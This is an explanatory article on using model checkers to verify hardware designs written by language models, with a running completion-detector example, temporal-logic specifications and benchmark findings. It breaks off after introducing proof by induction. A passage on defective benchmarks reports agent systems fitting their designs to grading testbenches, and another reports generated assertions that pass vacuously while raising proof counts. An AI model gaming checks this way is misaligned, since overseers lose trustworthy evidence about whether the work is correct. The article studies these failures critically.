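# Checking hardware designs written by language models with model checkers, and using counterexamples as feedback

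## Background: hardware designs, specifications and model checking

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a hardware design meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Chip engineers used it long before language models existed, and it can now also check designs that language models write. After a language model writes a design, the model checker examines every way the design can behave and returns either a proof that it meets the specification or a *counterexample*, a concrete run in which it fails. The language model can then use the counterexample to repair the design. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tried this cycle on a large collection of competition problems. One of them, a small circuit called a completion detector, is the example used throughout.

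### Registers, clock steps and runs

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a small memory that holds one or more bits. Logic between the registers computes each register's next value from the registers' current values and the circuit's inputs. At every tick of a clock signal, all the registers take on their new values together, regardless of the order in which the text lists them. Verilog is an industry-standard language for writing RTL descriptions. Software turns the Verilog text into a network of logic gates and then into a layout that a factory can produce.

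The completion detector serves n clients, where n is a size that the designer fixes later. Each client has one input wire, its bit of `finished`, and sets it high for a step when it has done its work. The circuit has one output, `allFinished`. The output may go high only when every client has signalled since the last time it was high. Clients need not signal together, so the circuit has to remember who has already done so, and it keeps that record in a register called `seen`. A correct design, slightly shorter than the one in *Natural Synthesis* but with the same behaviour, looks like this:

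```verilog
module detector #(parameter n = 3) (
  input          clk,
  input  [n-1:0] finished,      // one bit per client
  output         allFinished
);
  reg  [n-1:0] seen = 0;        // signals from earlier steps
  wire [n-1:0] next = seen | finished;   // plus this step's

  assign allFinished = &next;   // high if every bit is 1

  always @(posedge clk)         // at each clock tick:
    seen <= allFinished ? 0 : next;
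endmodule
```

The vertical bar combines two rows of bits, giving 1 wherever either row has a 1. The ampersand in front of `next` gives 1 only if all bits of `next` are 1. The last line of logic clears the record when the output is high and otherwise stores the updated one.

The *state* of a design is the content of all its registers at one moment. A *clock step* takes the present state and the present inputs and yields the outputs and the next state. A *run* is an endless sequence of such steps, starting from the initial state, with some choice of inputs at each. Here is the beginning of one run for three clients, with client 0 as the rightmost bit:

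| Step | `finished` | `seen` | `next` | `allFinished` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 000 | 001 | 0 |
| 1 | 000 | 001 | 001 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 001 | 111 | 1 |
| 3 | 010 | 000 | 010 | 0 |

Client 0 signals at step 0. The other two clients signal at step 2, and the output goes high in that same step. At step 3 the record is empty again, and client 1's new signal starts the next round.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

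Nobody can rewire a chip after production, so if a fault gets through, the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which is called a respin. In the most advanced processes, the new masks alone (the patterned plates that print the circuit onto silicon) cost millions of dollars, according to *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026). Companies therefore spend heavily on finding faults before production. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026), verification takes an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of developing a chip, and verification teams have about 14 engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 for design teams.

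Most of that work is simulation. An engineer writes a testbench, a program that feeds the design chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. *RTLLM* (2023), a benchmark of Verilog-writing tasks for language models, tests the models' designs this way, using a handful of test cases per task, each pairing input values with correct outputs.

Such a test can miss a fault in the detector. Suppose a language model omits the step that clears the record and ends the module with `seen <= next`. A testbench that makes every client signal once and then checks for a high output runs every line of the faulty design and passes it. The fault appears only one step later, when the output stays high although no client has signalled again. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such faults: language models write one token after another, while hardware consists of processes that run in parallel,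 and the models' accuracy drops sharply on control logic and on behaviour that spans several clock cycles.

More tests help, but a large design can have too many cases to test them all. With 27 clients, the largest size in the competition, `seen` can hold about 134 million values, and the inputs can take as many at each step. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about 570 years to try every combination once.

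*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.2 percent of the generated designs that passed all the testbenches in RTLLM failed formal verification. Li and colleagues cite this figure in a way that suggests it applies more broadly than it does. The designs all came from one model, GPT-4-Turbo, which is old by now, and the tasks were the 50 small designs in RTLLM's second version, whose reference solutions average 46 lines. Of all the designs the model wrote, 51.3 percent passed the testbenches and 28.6 percent also passed the formal check. The difference, 22.7 percent of all designs, is 44.2 percent of those that passed the testbenches, and these designs differed from what the benchmark required.

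For formal verification in that experiment, Jin and colleagues used equivalence checking, which proves that a generated design and a human-written reference give the same outputs for the same inputs. A design fails this check even if it differs from the reference only where the task description leaves the behaviour open, so some of the 44.2 percent may reflect harmless differences.

The testbenches were not especially thorough, exercising on average 96 percent of the lines in the reference designs. For their own benchmark of 60 larger modules, Jin and colleagues wrote testbenches that exercise every line. Even so, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate fell from 9.4 percent under testing to 4.4 percent under the formal check, and GPT-4o's fell from 10.9 to 8.8 percent. For o1-preview, which they sampled only once per task because of its cost, both rates were 13.3 percent. I would therefore not apply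 the 44.2 percent figure to any other model or benchmark, but the gap it measures is real, and full line coverage does not eliminate it.

### Requirements in temporal logic

A model checker needs unambiguous requirements. For circuits that run indefinitely, these are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is built from statements about a single step, such as "`allFinished` is high", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and operators that refer to later steps.

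| Formula | Name | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a is true at step t + 1 |
| G a | always | a is true at step t and at every later step |
| F a | eventually | a is true at step t or at some later step |
| a U b | until | b is true at step t or later, and a is true at every step from t up to that point |
| a W b | weak until | a U b is true, or a is true at every step from t on |

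A design satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0 of every run, whatever inputs arrive.

The detector has three requirements. At the start, the output must stay low until each client has signalled:

`¬allFinished W finished[i]`, for every client i

Whenever the output has been high, the same wait begins afresh at the next step:

`G (allFinished → X (¬allFinished W finished[i]))`, for every client i

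And the detector must report completion at some point. At every step, if all clients signal now or later, the output must go high now or later:

`G ((F finished[0] ∧ … ∧ F finished[n-1]) → F allFinished)`

The choice of W over U matters. With U, the formula would be false on any run in which some client never signals, and no design can make its clients signal. The last formula sets no deadline, so a design that reported completion one step late would also be correct. (*Natural Synthesis* writes that formula the other way round: if the output stays low for ever, some client never signals again. The two forms are equivalent.)

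The published specification is written in TLSF, the text format of the annual synthesis competition, and puts the opening wait in a section named INITIALLY. According to the prompt in *Natural Synthesis*, TLSF treats anything in that section as an assumption, and if the assumption is false, the design does not have to meet its other requirements. The English description and the formulas above instead make the opening wait a requirement on the design.

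### Safety, liveness and the shape of a counterexample

The two waiting requirements are *safety* properties, which means that they forbid something and that a finite part of a run is enough to show any violation. The detector that never clears its record fails in two steps. With two clients, both signal at step 0 and the output correctly goes high. At step 1 neither client signals, but the output is high again. No later step can undo this violation, so the checker can stop there and return the two steps, with the inputs and register contents at each.

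The requirement to report completion is a *liveness* property, meaning that something must eventually happen. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the output might still go high at the next step. A design whose output is always low satisfies both waiting requirements, and only the liveness requirement rules it out.

A violation of a liveness property is therefore an infinite run. A checker presents it in finite form as a *stem*, a finite opening sequence of steps that may be empty, followed by a *loop* of steps that repeats forever. A design has finitely many registers and so finitely many states, and by a standard result, if such a design violates an LTL formula, at least one violating run ends in a loop.

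Suppose a detector for two clients has no `seen` register and sets `allFinished` high only when both clients signal in the same step. It is safe because it never reports completion too early, but it can miss later completions. In one counterexample, both clients signal at step 0 and then alternate forever, with client 0 signalling at step 1 and client 1 at step 2. Step 0 is the stem, and steps 1 and 2 are the loop. The output never goes high again after step 0, although both clients keep signalling. This is a violation only because the loop repeats forever, so the listed steps show no error if they are read as a finite run.

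### Constructing a design and checking one

*Synthesis* is the problem of finding a design that satisfies a specification, or proving that none exists. For example, no design could satisfy a specification that required the detector to go high one step before the last client signals, because its output cannot depend on future inputs. *Model checking* is the problem of determining whether a finished design satisfies the specification.

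A synthesis tool that turned requirements directly into correct circuits would make both manual design and manual bug-fixing unnecessary. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber published a solution in 1969. Industry has adopted little of this work, and *Natural Synthesis* attributes this largely to synthesis's reputation for computational difficulty. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is 2-EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the specification, and no algorithm can avoid growth of that order. If a specification of size 5 took 2^32 operations, about four billion, one of size 6 would take 2^64, which is four billion times as many.

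Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the design and the formula. The known algorithms can take exponential time, but not doubly exponential time.

This gap makes guessing attractive. A language model offers no guarantee that its Verilog is correct, but it does not have to, because the checker's verdict does not depend on where the design came from. Each guess takes one check, which yields either a counterexample or a proof that the design is correct, without the doubly exponential search. Researchers had already tried the idea with smaller neural networks trained for the purpose, and *Natural Synthesis* applies it with general-purpose reasoning models.

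The complexity classes somewhat overstate the advantage of guessing a design and checking it. They describe worst cases, and the time a check takes depends on the size of the design as well as the specification. For some specifications, every correct design is exponentially larger than the specification, so a correct guess would be too long to write down or check. The method is useful when a short correct design exists, as it does for the detector, whose text is the same dozen lines for 3 clients or 27. Checking can also be the slow part in practice. In *Natural Synthesis*, a significant fraction of the problems stayed unresolved because the checker ran out of time.

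Commercial chip-design agents of 2026 also leave the checking to established tools. Synopsys (2026) announced agents that write RTL and then repeatedly verify it with conventional design software, and Cadence (2026) announced agents that call the company's existing tools. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes how agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all depend on older tools in this way.

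## Writing the specification, and testing whether it says what was meant

A model checker checks a design against a formal specification. If the specification omits or misstates a requirement, the checker's verdict can be correct for the specification but wrong about whether the circuit does what the customer wanted. Language models now write many of these specifications too, so specifications need as much scrutiny as designs.

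### Formulas, assertions and reference programs

The LTL formulas for the completion detector mention only its inputs and output, so they apply to any design with those ports, whatever registers it has inside. Designers are free to choose any behaviour the formulas don't constrain. LTL formulas can also express liveness. However, writing them takes training in temporal logic, and a slip as small as writing U instead of W changes the meaning. Model checking against the formulas also won't catch faults in behaviour that none of them covers.

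Chip companies more often write assertions. An assertion is a property in SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, that engineers place inside a design or attach to it from a separate file. About 80 percent of the projects that verify with assertions use this language, according to Zheng and colleagues. Verification engineers write the assertions by hand from specification documents, together with assumptions that restrict the inputs the checker considers. SystemVerilog has operators for "until" and "eventually", so it could express all three of the detector's requirements. It can also name internal registers:

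```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) allFinished |=> seen == 0);
```

The arrow `|=>` means "implies, at the next step", so the record must be empty one step after a high output. The detector that never clears its record fails this assertion, and the failure identifies the faulty register. But a correct detector would also fail if it used `seen` differently, say to mark the clients still missing. Each such assertion covers one local rule, and even a long list of them can leave most of a design unchecked.

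A reference program specifies the output for every sequence of inputs, so equivalence checking against it catches every difference in behaviour and misses only faults in the reference itself. It also rejects harmless differences, such as reporting completion one step late. The main drawback is that somebody has to write a second complete implementation. FormalRTL (2026) relies on software reference programs, but Li and colleagues point out that a new design often has no reference.

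Standards for memory chips such as DDR are long, and their commands interact under complex timing rules, so isolated assertions are poorly suited to them. In *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026), language models translate the whole standard into one executable model, which engineers can use to derive assertions and other checks.

### How TLSF combines assumptions and guarantees

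Few circuits have to work in every environment. An arbiter that shares a bus among clients, for example, may rely on each client to release the bus at some point. A TLSF file therefore separates what the environment must do from what the design must do. Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier (2023), in *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2*, define six optional sections for this:

| Kind of property | Assumed of the environment | Required of the design |
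|---|---|---|
| Initial | INITIALLY | PRESET |
| True at every step | REQUIRE | ASSERT |
| Any other LTL formula | ASSUME | GUARANTEE |

Under the standard semantics, the sections combine into one formula:

`INITIALLY → (PRESET ∧ ((G REQUIRE ∧ ASSUME) → (G ASSERT ∧ GUARANTEE)))`

If INITIALLY is true on a run, the design must satisfy PRESET whatever else the environment does. The design must satisfy ASSERT and GUARANTEE only on runs where the environment satisfies REQUIRE at every step and satisfies ASSUME.

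A faulty design can pass the published detector specification because the opening wait is under INITIALLY. An example is the correct detector with an added one-bit register that forces the output high at step 0. If all clients signal at step 0, the high output is correct, and the design behaves properly from then on. If any client does not signal at step 0, the high output makes the INITIALLY condition false, which makes the formula true for the entire run. The altered detector therefore passes on every run, although it may report completion before any client has finished. Moving the wait to PRESET would prevent this. The Verilog solution printed in *Natural Synthesis* is correct under either reading, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

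A design can also avoid meeting its obligations by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, includes a TLSF file for a two-player board game, with the same rules under REQUIRE for the environment and under ASSERT for the design. In such a game, the standard formula would accept a design that makes an illegal move if that move leaves the opponent with no legal move, because the opponent then violates REQUIRE. Jacobs and colleagues also define a strict semantics, which adds the condition `ASSERT W ¬REQUIRE`, so that the design must follow its rules at least until the environment has broken one.

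The header of a TLSF file also specifies the type of circuit. In a Mealy circuit, the output may depend on the inputs of the same step, as the detector's does, while in a Moore circuit it depends only on the registers. Some specifications have a Mealy solution but no Moore solution, so entering the wrong type can leave a solvable problem with no solution.

### From English to TLSF

*Natural Synthesis* measured how well a language model can produce such a specification from a description in English. The dataset contains 57 problems from the synthesis competition, each with its size set to the largest value that occurs there, and the researchers wrote an English description of each by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, translated the descriptions into TLSF. Its prompt included the full TLSF grammar, and it had three attempts at each translation, with feedback on syntax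 errors. The researchers then used Spot to test whether each translation was equivalent to the original formal specification, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfy both. The averages over three repetitions were:

| Result of the translation | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Syntax still wrong after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Proved inequivalent | 8.7 |
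| Undecided after 30 minutes | 26.3 |

Spot could determine equivalence for only 18 of the 57 translations, and about half of those 18 were equivalent. The proportion of equivalent translations may well differ among the 26.3 undecided cases, whose formulas were too hard for the tool.

A translation can also be inequivalent to the original without being wrong. *Natural Synthesis* notes that English descriptions can be ambiguous and that a translation may be stricter than the original without contradicting the description. A faithful translation of the detector's English description would also count as inequivalent, because of the misplaced opening wait.

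Next, the model wrote a Verilog design from each translation, and the researchers checked it against both the original specification and the model's translation. They also had the model write designs directly from the English, without a formal specification.

| How the model wrote the design | Satisfies the original specification | Satisfies the model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| From its own TLSF translation | 30.0 | 33.7 |
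| Directly from the English | 31.7 | 30.7 |

Of the designs written from a translation, 25.7 satisfied both specifications. The other 8.0 of the 33.7 designs that passed the check against the model's own specification, nearly a quarter, were not shown to meet the original. Some of these may be correct, because a check that ran out of time also counts as unsolved. *Natural Synthesis* concludes that shifts in meaning are not a dominant problem, which is fair for the dataset as a whole. But an engineer who starts from English has no original specification to compare with, and so could not tell which of the 33.7 successes are doubtful.

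Another 4.3 designs satisfied the original specification but not the translation. Broken syntax probably explains some of these, since the model wrote several correct circuits from files that the tools could not read, and no design can pass a check against such a file. Because correcting the syntax sometimes changed the meaning, the researchers gave the model its first translation, errors included, and used the corrected version only for checking.

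The formal translation did not help the model write correct designs. The model solved 31.7 when it worked directly from the English description and 30.0 when it worked from its own translation, a difference not much larger than the variation between repetitions. It solved 38.3 when it received the original formal specification. The translation is still necessary for checking, because a model checker cannot work from English. Writing the design directly from the description also provides a test, because the design and the translation are then separate readings of the same text, and a disagreement between them points to a mistake or an ambiguity. But both readings come from the same model, so they may share a misunderstanding.

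### Testing a contract before building on it

Li and colleagues test the specification more thoroughly before any design exists. Their system translates the English description into a *contract*, written in a subset of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The contract specifies what must hold at the start and throughout operation, and what the module may assume about its surroundings.

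Static checks first reject syntax errors and constructs that hardware cannot implement. Dafny then checks that the contract's clauses are consistent, that they constrain every output and register, and that they agree with any tables and diagrams in the description that can be interpreted formally. Next, a language model compares a back-translation of the contract with the original description. After each failure, the model revises the contract, up to a fixed number of attempts. An engineer can then review and amend the contract, using the reference in each clause to the requirement it formalizes.

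These tests catch different mistakes. Suppose the detector's contract lacks the liveness requirement. Its clauses are still consistent and still constrain the output, so Dafny reports no error. But the back-translation would contain no sentence about the output ever going high, and a reader who compared it with the description would have a good chance of noticing the omission. The misplaced opening wait would also look odd in English: "if the output stays low until every client has signalled, then the following must hold".

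An example from Li and colleagues shows that a consistent contract can require very little. Their module computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers held in registers, and the contract requires that this divisor never change. To keep the example short, they leave out the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, and they prove progress separately. A module that never changed its registers would satisfy the contract as printed, even though the contract constrains both registers.

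The evidence that the translation works is indirect. Designs derived from contracts were tested on 210 benchmark problems without known defects, and they passed the benchmarks' tests on 202 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 201 with Gemini 4 Argon. Few contracts for problems of this size can therefore have been badly wrong. Li and colleagues still list the need for human validation as a limitation of their method.

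A different test is possible when the RTL already exists but has no specification. In *SpecLoop*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an English specification of the RTL and then rebuild the RTL from that specification alone. An equivalence checker compares the two versions. A match shows that the specification is detailed enough to determine the behaviour. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the specification may be wrong or ambiguous, or the model may have misread a good one. Chang and colleagues therefore repeat the rebuilding before they revise the specification. They also withhold the checker's reports from the rebuilding step, since those would reveal parts of the original. The method does not check whether the original behaviour was intended, so if the RTL contains a fault, an accurate specification will describe that fault too.

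### Benchmarks whose tests contradict their prompts

A benchmark problem expresses the same requirement in its prompt, reference design and testbench, and these do not always agree. Li and colleagues audited 236 problems from VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, three public suites for Verilog generation, and found 26 with defects that affect the verdict. Fourteen of these were among the 30 problems they took from ChipBench.

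In nine of the 26, the prompt specifies one behaviour and the testbench checks for another, so a design can pass only by departing from the prompt. In another nine, the testbench is unreliable. Some of these testbenches reject even the reference design, and others give results that depend on the order in which the simulator processes events. The remaining eight prompts leave some behaviour unspecified or describe it inconsistently, but the testbench accepts only one interpretation.

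Li and colleagues compared their system with MAGE and ACE-RTL, two agent systems that by default revise their designs using feedback from the same testbench that later grades them. With Gemini 4 Argon, each passed eight of the nine contradictory problems. Without access to the testbench, MAGE passed one. Of all 26 defective problems, MAGE passed 23 with access and 11 without. A high score on such problems therefore measures how well a system fits its design to the test.

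A formal proof doesn't protect against a faulty test if the specification follows that test. Li and colleagues ran their system on problems whose prompts contradicted the testbenches. It passed none of them with the original prompts. After they amended the prompts to match the testbenches, it passed six, each with a proof that the design met its contract.

However, their system could help detect ambiguity. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to list the behaviours that a contract left open and to produce five varied designs for each problem. On every ambiguous problem, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. An engineer can use such a pair to find out which behaviour the customer wants.

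### How good are assertions written by language models?

Language models write valid assertions fairly reliably, but these assertions catch few faults. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 83 open-source designs averaging 2,888 lines. In the main experiment, each model received only the English specification. The researchers ran the resulting assertions on the verified original design, kept those the checker proved, and tried them on 20 altered copies of the design, each with one injected fault, such as a deleted branch or two swapped connections.

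Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in a single run. About 93 percent of its output was syntactically valid and the checker proved 21 of its 38 assertions per design, but the proved assertions caught only 11.7 percent of the injected faults. When assertions from three runs were merged, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, catching 18.5 percent. Newer models may do better. Equivalence checking against the original design would have caught all these faults, because Wu and colleagues had already used it to discard any altered copy that behaved like the original.

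One reason for the low figures is that many assertions constrain little of the logic their signals depend on. The signals in Claude's assertions depended on about 66 percent of the logic in the designs, but the proofs needed only 23 percent. For instance, an assertion that two signals are never high together may constrain almost none of the large circuit that drives them.

An assertion can look right and check nothing. In *FVEval*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to formalize the requirement that, after a write to a queue, data eventually leaves it. GPT-4o's answer lacked the keyword `strong`. Without it, a SystemVerilog assertion of this kind fails only if some finite part of a run makes a later departure impossible, and no finite part can do that. The assertion would therefore pass on a queue that never delivered anything. Kang and colleagues scored it as partly correct because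 the expert's assertion implies it. Across 79 requirements with expert-written assertions, 91 percent of GPT-4o's answers had valid syntax, but only 46 percent were equivalent to the expert's. In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also test for implication in both directions. This exposes such errors but requires a correct assertion for comparison.

Without one, developers tend to count proved assertions, which can mislead. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) made the description of a four-bit adder deliberately vague. The model produced eight assertions from the vaguest version, and the checker proved all eight, but they covered only 7.5 percent of the design. Feedback from the checker can raise the number of proofs without improving the assertions. Zheng and colleagues warn that a search that rewards proofs may favour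 assertions that are weak or that pass vacuously because the situation they describe never arises.

More careful preparation helps to some extent. In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models* (2026), Müller, Jha and colleagues split long specifications into single properties before generating assertions. On a timer from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, GPT-5 mini's assertions covered 67.6 percent of the design, compared with 36.3 percent for GPT-5 Chat with a single prompt. On a second block the gain was small, 38.4 percent compared with 31.4, and only 24 percent of the assertions had valid syntax. Because the two methods used different models, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the preparation.

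Assertions are least trustworthy when a model derives them from the code under test. Mali and Karfa showed this with a fault in the adder's carry logic. A bit position should produce a carry whenever at least two of its three inputs are 1, but the faulty version does so only when both operand bits are 1, so 3 + 1 gives 0. A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty code, and the checker proved only five of them on the correct adder. Some of the other nine may have failed for unrelated reasons, but an assertion that copies the wrong carry rule passes on the faulty adder and fails on the correct one.

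Assertions written without any reference to the code may name signals that the design doesn't have, because a specification may not contain the design's signal names. In another of Mali and Karfa's trials, four of 20 assertions referred to a signal that existed only in the specification. Müller and colleagues therefore extract only the signal names from the RTL. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) also lets the model see some of the statements that drive the relevant signals, but the required behaviour must come from the specification, and each assertion must come with a record of what was taken from the code and why that does not contradict the specification. Internal modules may have no specification, since designers often divide up the work in their heads. *DeepAssert* (2025) uses a language model to infer the missing specifications without relying on how the RTL implements the modules.

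Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model receives both the specification and faulty code. On some designs, including a small encryption circuit, having both helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 write assertions that exposed the faults. On larger ones, such as the openMSP430 processor, its assertions caught fewer faults than when it had seen the correct code. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because faults are harder to locate in a large design, so the model may follow the code where it conflicts with the specification.

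## Running the check on a design of fixed size and reading the verdict

Once the specification and the design's size are settled, the check runs without human help and ends in one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. *Natural Synthesis* gives the model checker up to 600 seconds and 32 GB of memory. The model checker works on a translation of the Verilog, so its verdict applies to the original design only if the translation behaves the same way.

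### From Verilog to a network of gates

The translation starts with Yosys, an open-source program that turns Verilog into gates. It produces a file in AIGER format, which describes a circuit using only two-input AND gates, inverters and one-bit registers. The researchers ran these Yosys commands, with further rounds of `opt` in between:

| Command | Effect on the design |
|---|---|
| `hierarchy` | Finds the top module and checks that the modules it uses exist |
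| `proc` | Turns `always` blocks into registers and logic |
| `flatten` | Merges all modules into one |
| `opt` | Simplifies the logic |
| `memory` | Turns memory arrays into registers and logic |
| `techmap` | Replaces adders and other large blocks with gates |
| `dffunmap` | Replaces registers that have enable or reset inputs with plain registers and extra logic |
| `abc -g AND` | Rewrites the logic using AND gates and inverters |
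| `delete` | Removes the clock input |

The detector stays small. For two clients it needs two registers and five AND gates. Two of the gates add new signals to the record (each works as an OR gate, which is an AND gate with its inputs and output inverted), one computes the output, and two clear the record. For 27 clients it needs 27 registers and 80 gates.

A second program, aigtosmv, translates the AIGER file into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK). nuXmv then checks the circuit against the LTL formula produced by expanding the TLSF file at the chosen size.

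Each translation step must leave the outputs unchanged for every sequence of inputs, so it must keep the registers' starting values. In the original AIGER format, every register starts at 0. Suppose a language model writes a correct detector whose register marks the clients still missing, with every bit starting at 1. If the translation lost those values, the bits would start at 0 and no client would seem to be missing. The output would go high at step 0, and the checker would report a violation that the Verilog design cannot produce.

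A register without a starting value carries the opposite risk. In a real chip it may power up as 0 or 1, and if the translation always started it at 0, a proof would not cover the case where it starts at 1. YosysHQ's *write_aiger*, the documentation for the Yosys command that writes AIGER files, describes an option that adds an extra input for each such register, so that the checker considers both values. The recipe in *Natural Synthesis* stops before this command, so it does not show which setting the researchers used.

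Wire names matter too, because the formula refers to wires by name, such as `finished[0]`, while AIGER numbers its wires and keeps their names in an optional table. Swapping two clients would not affect the verdict on the detector, which treats all clients alike, but it could make the checker report a violation in a correct arbiter that must give client 0 priority.

Every AIGER register updates exactly once per step, so removing the clock is harmless only if all registers update on the same edge of the same clock. The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* therefore allows only one clock input. The paper also notes that the method covers only a fragment of Verilog, but that this fragment is large enough for these problems.

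Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, found a translation step that dropped the property being checked. Engineers can use a `bind` directive to attach a separate module of assertions to a design. The built-in SystemVerilog reader of Yosys 0.61 discarded the attached module, giving only a generic notice about removing an unused module. With no assertions left to check, the tool reported a pass on a faulty design. When Tran placed the same assertions directly inside that design, the tool reported a violation. *Natural Synthesis* avoids this problem because its formula does not pass through Yosys.

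### One check for each guarantee

With A for a specification's combined assumptions and g₁ to gₘ for its guarantees, *Natural Synthesis* splits the check using an equivalence:

`A → (g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₘ)` is the same as `(A → g₁) ∧ … ∧ (A → gₘ)`

A design satisfies the formula on the right if every run satisfies all m parts. The checker can therefore check the parts one at a time, as long as each part keeps all the assumptions. With two clients, the detector's requirements split into five checks: two for the opening waits, two for the later waits and one for the requirement to report completion. With 27 clients, there are 55 checks.

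If all m checks end in a proof, the design meets the whole specification. A single violation is enough to reject it, even if other checks ran out of time. If no check finds a violation but at least one is undecided, the overall verdict is unknown.

The split makes each formula smaller and identifies the broken guarantee. If only the check for `A → g₄` fails, the design breaks g₄, and the counterexample is a run on which all the assumptions hold and g₄ does not. The detector that never clears its record fails the checks for both later waits and passes the other three, which suggests that the fault lies in what happens after a high output.

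Synthesis cannot be split in this way, because requirements that can be met separately may conflict. For example, one design can keep its output always high and another can keep it always low, but no design can do both. Model checking can be split because all m checks apply to the same finished design.

### Checking a claim that no design can work

Some specifications in the synthesis competition are unrealizable, meaning that no design can satisfy them. Asserting that a specification is unrealizable doesn't prove it, so the language model is prompted to write an *environment*, a Verilog module that takes the design's outputs as inputs and produces the design's inputs as outputs. The environment must make the specification false whatever the design does.

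For example, suppose that an output `out` must always equal the value that an input `in` will have one step later, written `G (out ↔ X in)`. An environment can defeat any design by storing `out` in a register and sending back the opposite value at the next step:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) in <= ~out;
```

The checker treats `out` as a free input and proves that the negation of the specification is true on every run of this module. Any design connected to the environment would produce one of those runs, so every design violates the specification.

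The negation requires all the assumptions to hold and at least one guarantee to fail. *Natural Synthesis* splits this check by assumption, proving for each assumption aᵢ that aᵢ holds and that the guarantees do not all hold. Splitting by guarantee would be wrong here because the environment may break different guarantees on different runs.

The argument also depends on the order in which inputs and outputs are set. A Mealy design's output can depend on the inputs of the same step, so the environment must set those inputs independently of that step's output. For example, a plain wire from `in` to `out` satisfies the specification `G (out ↔ in)`. An environment with the line `assign in = ~out` would still pass the swapped check, because `in` and `out` differ at every step. But connecting this environment to the wire would require `in` to equal its own negation, which is impossible.

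To exclude such modules, a Mealy environment's outputs must depend only on its registers. (In a Moore circuit the design's output is set first, so the environment may use the current output.) The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* does not state this restriction, and the printed Yosys and nuXmv scripts do not test for it. Unless another part of the pipeline enforces it, some claims of unrealizability could have passed wrongly. The competition's metadata could not catch all such cases, because they list only 419 of the 1,586 specifications as unrealizable and leave 709 undetermined. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, produced 752 successful environments on its first attempts, so at least 333 of them have no listed answer to confirm them. An easy way to settle the matter would be to check each module for a path from its inputs to its outputs that passes through no register.

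### Bounded model checking

A model checker turns the LTL requirement into a *monitor*, an extra circuit that runs beside the design and marks the steps that matter for a violation. It then passes much of its work to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

nuXmv builds its monitors automatically, but a simpler one written by hand shows the idea for the detector's waiting requirements. It has a register `heard` with one bit per client, which is 1 if the client has signalled since the output was last high. A step is bad if the output is high and, for some client i, both `heard[i]` and `finished[i]` are 0. In the correct detector, `heard` always equals `seen`. The monitor computes it only from the design's inputs and output, however, so it remains right when the design's own record is wrong.

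Bounded model checking searches for a violation at step k by asking the solver whether this formula can be true:

`I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, x₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, xₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ, xₖ)`

Here s₀ to sₖ are the contents of all registers at each step, including the monitor's, and x₀ to xₖ are the inputs. I is true of the starting states, T is true when the inputs take the circuit from one state to the next, and Bad is true of a bad step. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they form a counterexample. The checker tries k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, so no counterexample is shorter than the first one it finds. For a liveness property, the formula also requires the last state to lead back to an earlier one, so that the run forms a loop.

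If the search reaches its bound without finding a counterexample, longer runs remain unexamined and the verdict is unknown. *Getting started with BMC*, a tutorial for nuXmv's predecessor, NuSMV, shows this with a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and starts again. The tutorial checks the false claim that the value after 4 is always 6. The counter reaches 4 at step 4 and moves to 5 at step 5, so a search with bound 4 misses the counterexample that a search with bound 5 finds.

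Faults in real designs can lie much deeper. One of Tran's test designs is an 8-bit counter, which has to count through all its other values before it reaches its top value and wraps around. Tran says this requires a search of 256 cycles or more. At the default depth, the tool found no run that reached the top value, although the counter was correct and could reach it. A search of that depth would also have missed a fault in the wrap-around. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, which exceeds four billion for a 32-bit counter.

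Bounded model checking can prove a safety property if the bound is large enough to cover every reachable state. The detector is an easy case because every record the correct design can hold is reachable from the empty one in a single step. For most designs, though, finding a large enough bound is hard.

### Proof by induction

With induction, the checker tries to prove that the property holds in every starting state, and that whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in the next. If both are true, the property holds in runs of any length, so the checker doesn't need to follow runs from the start.

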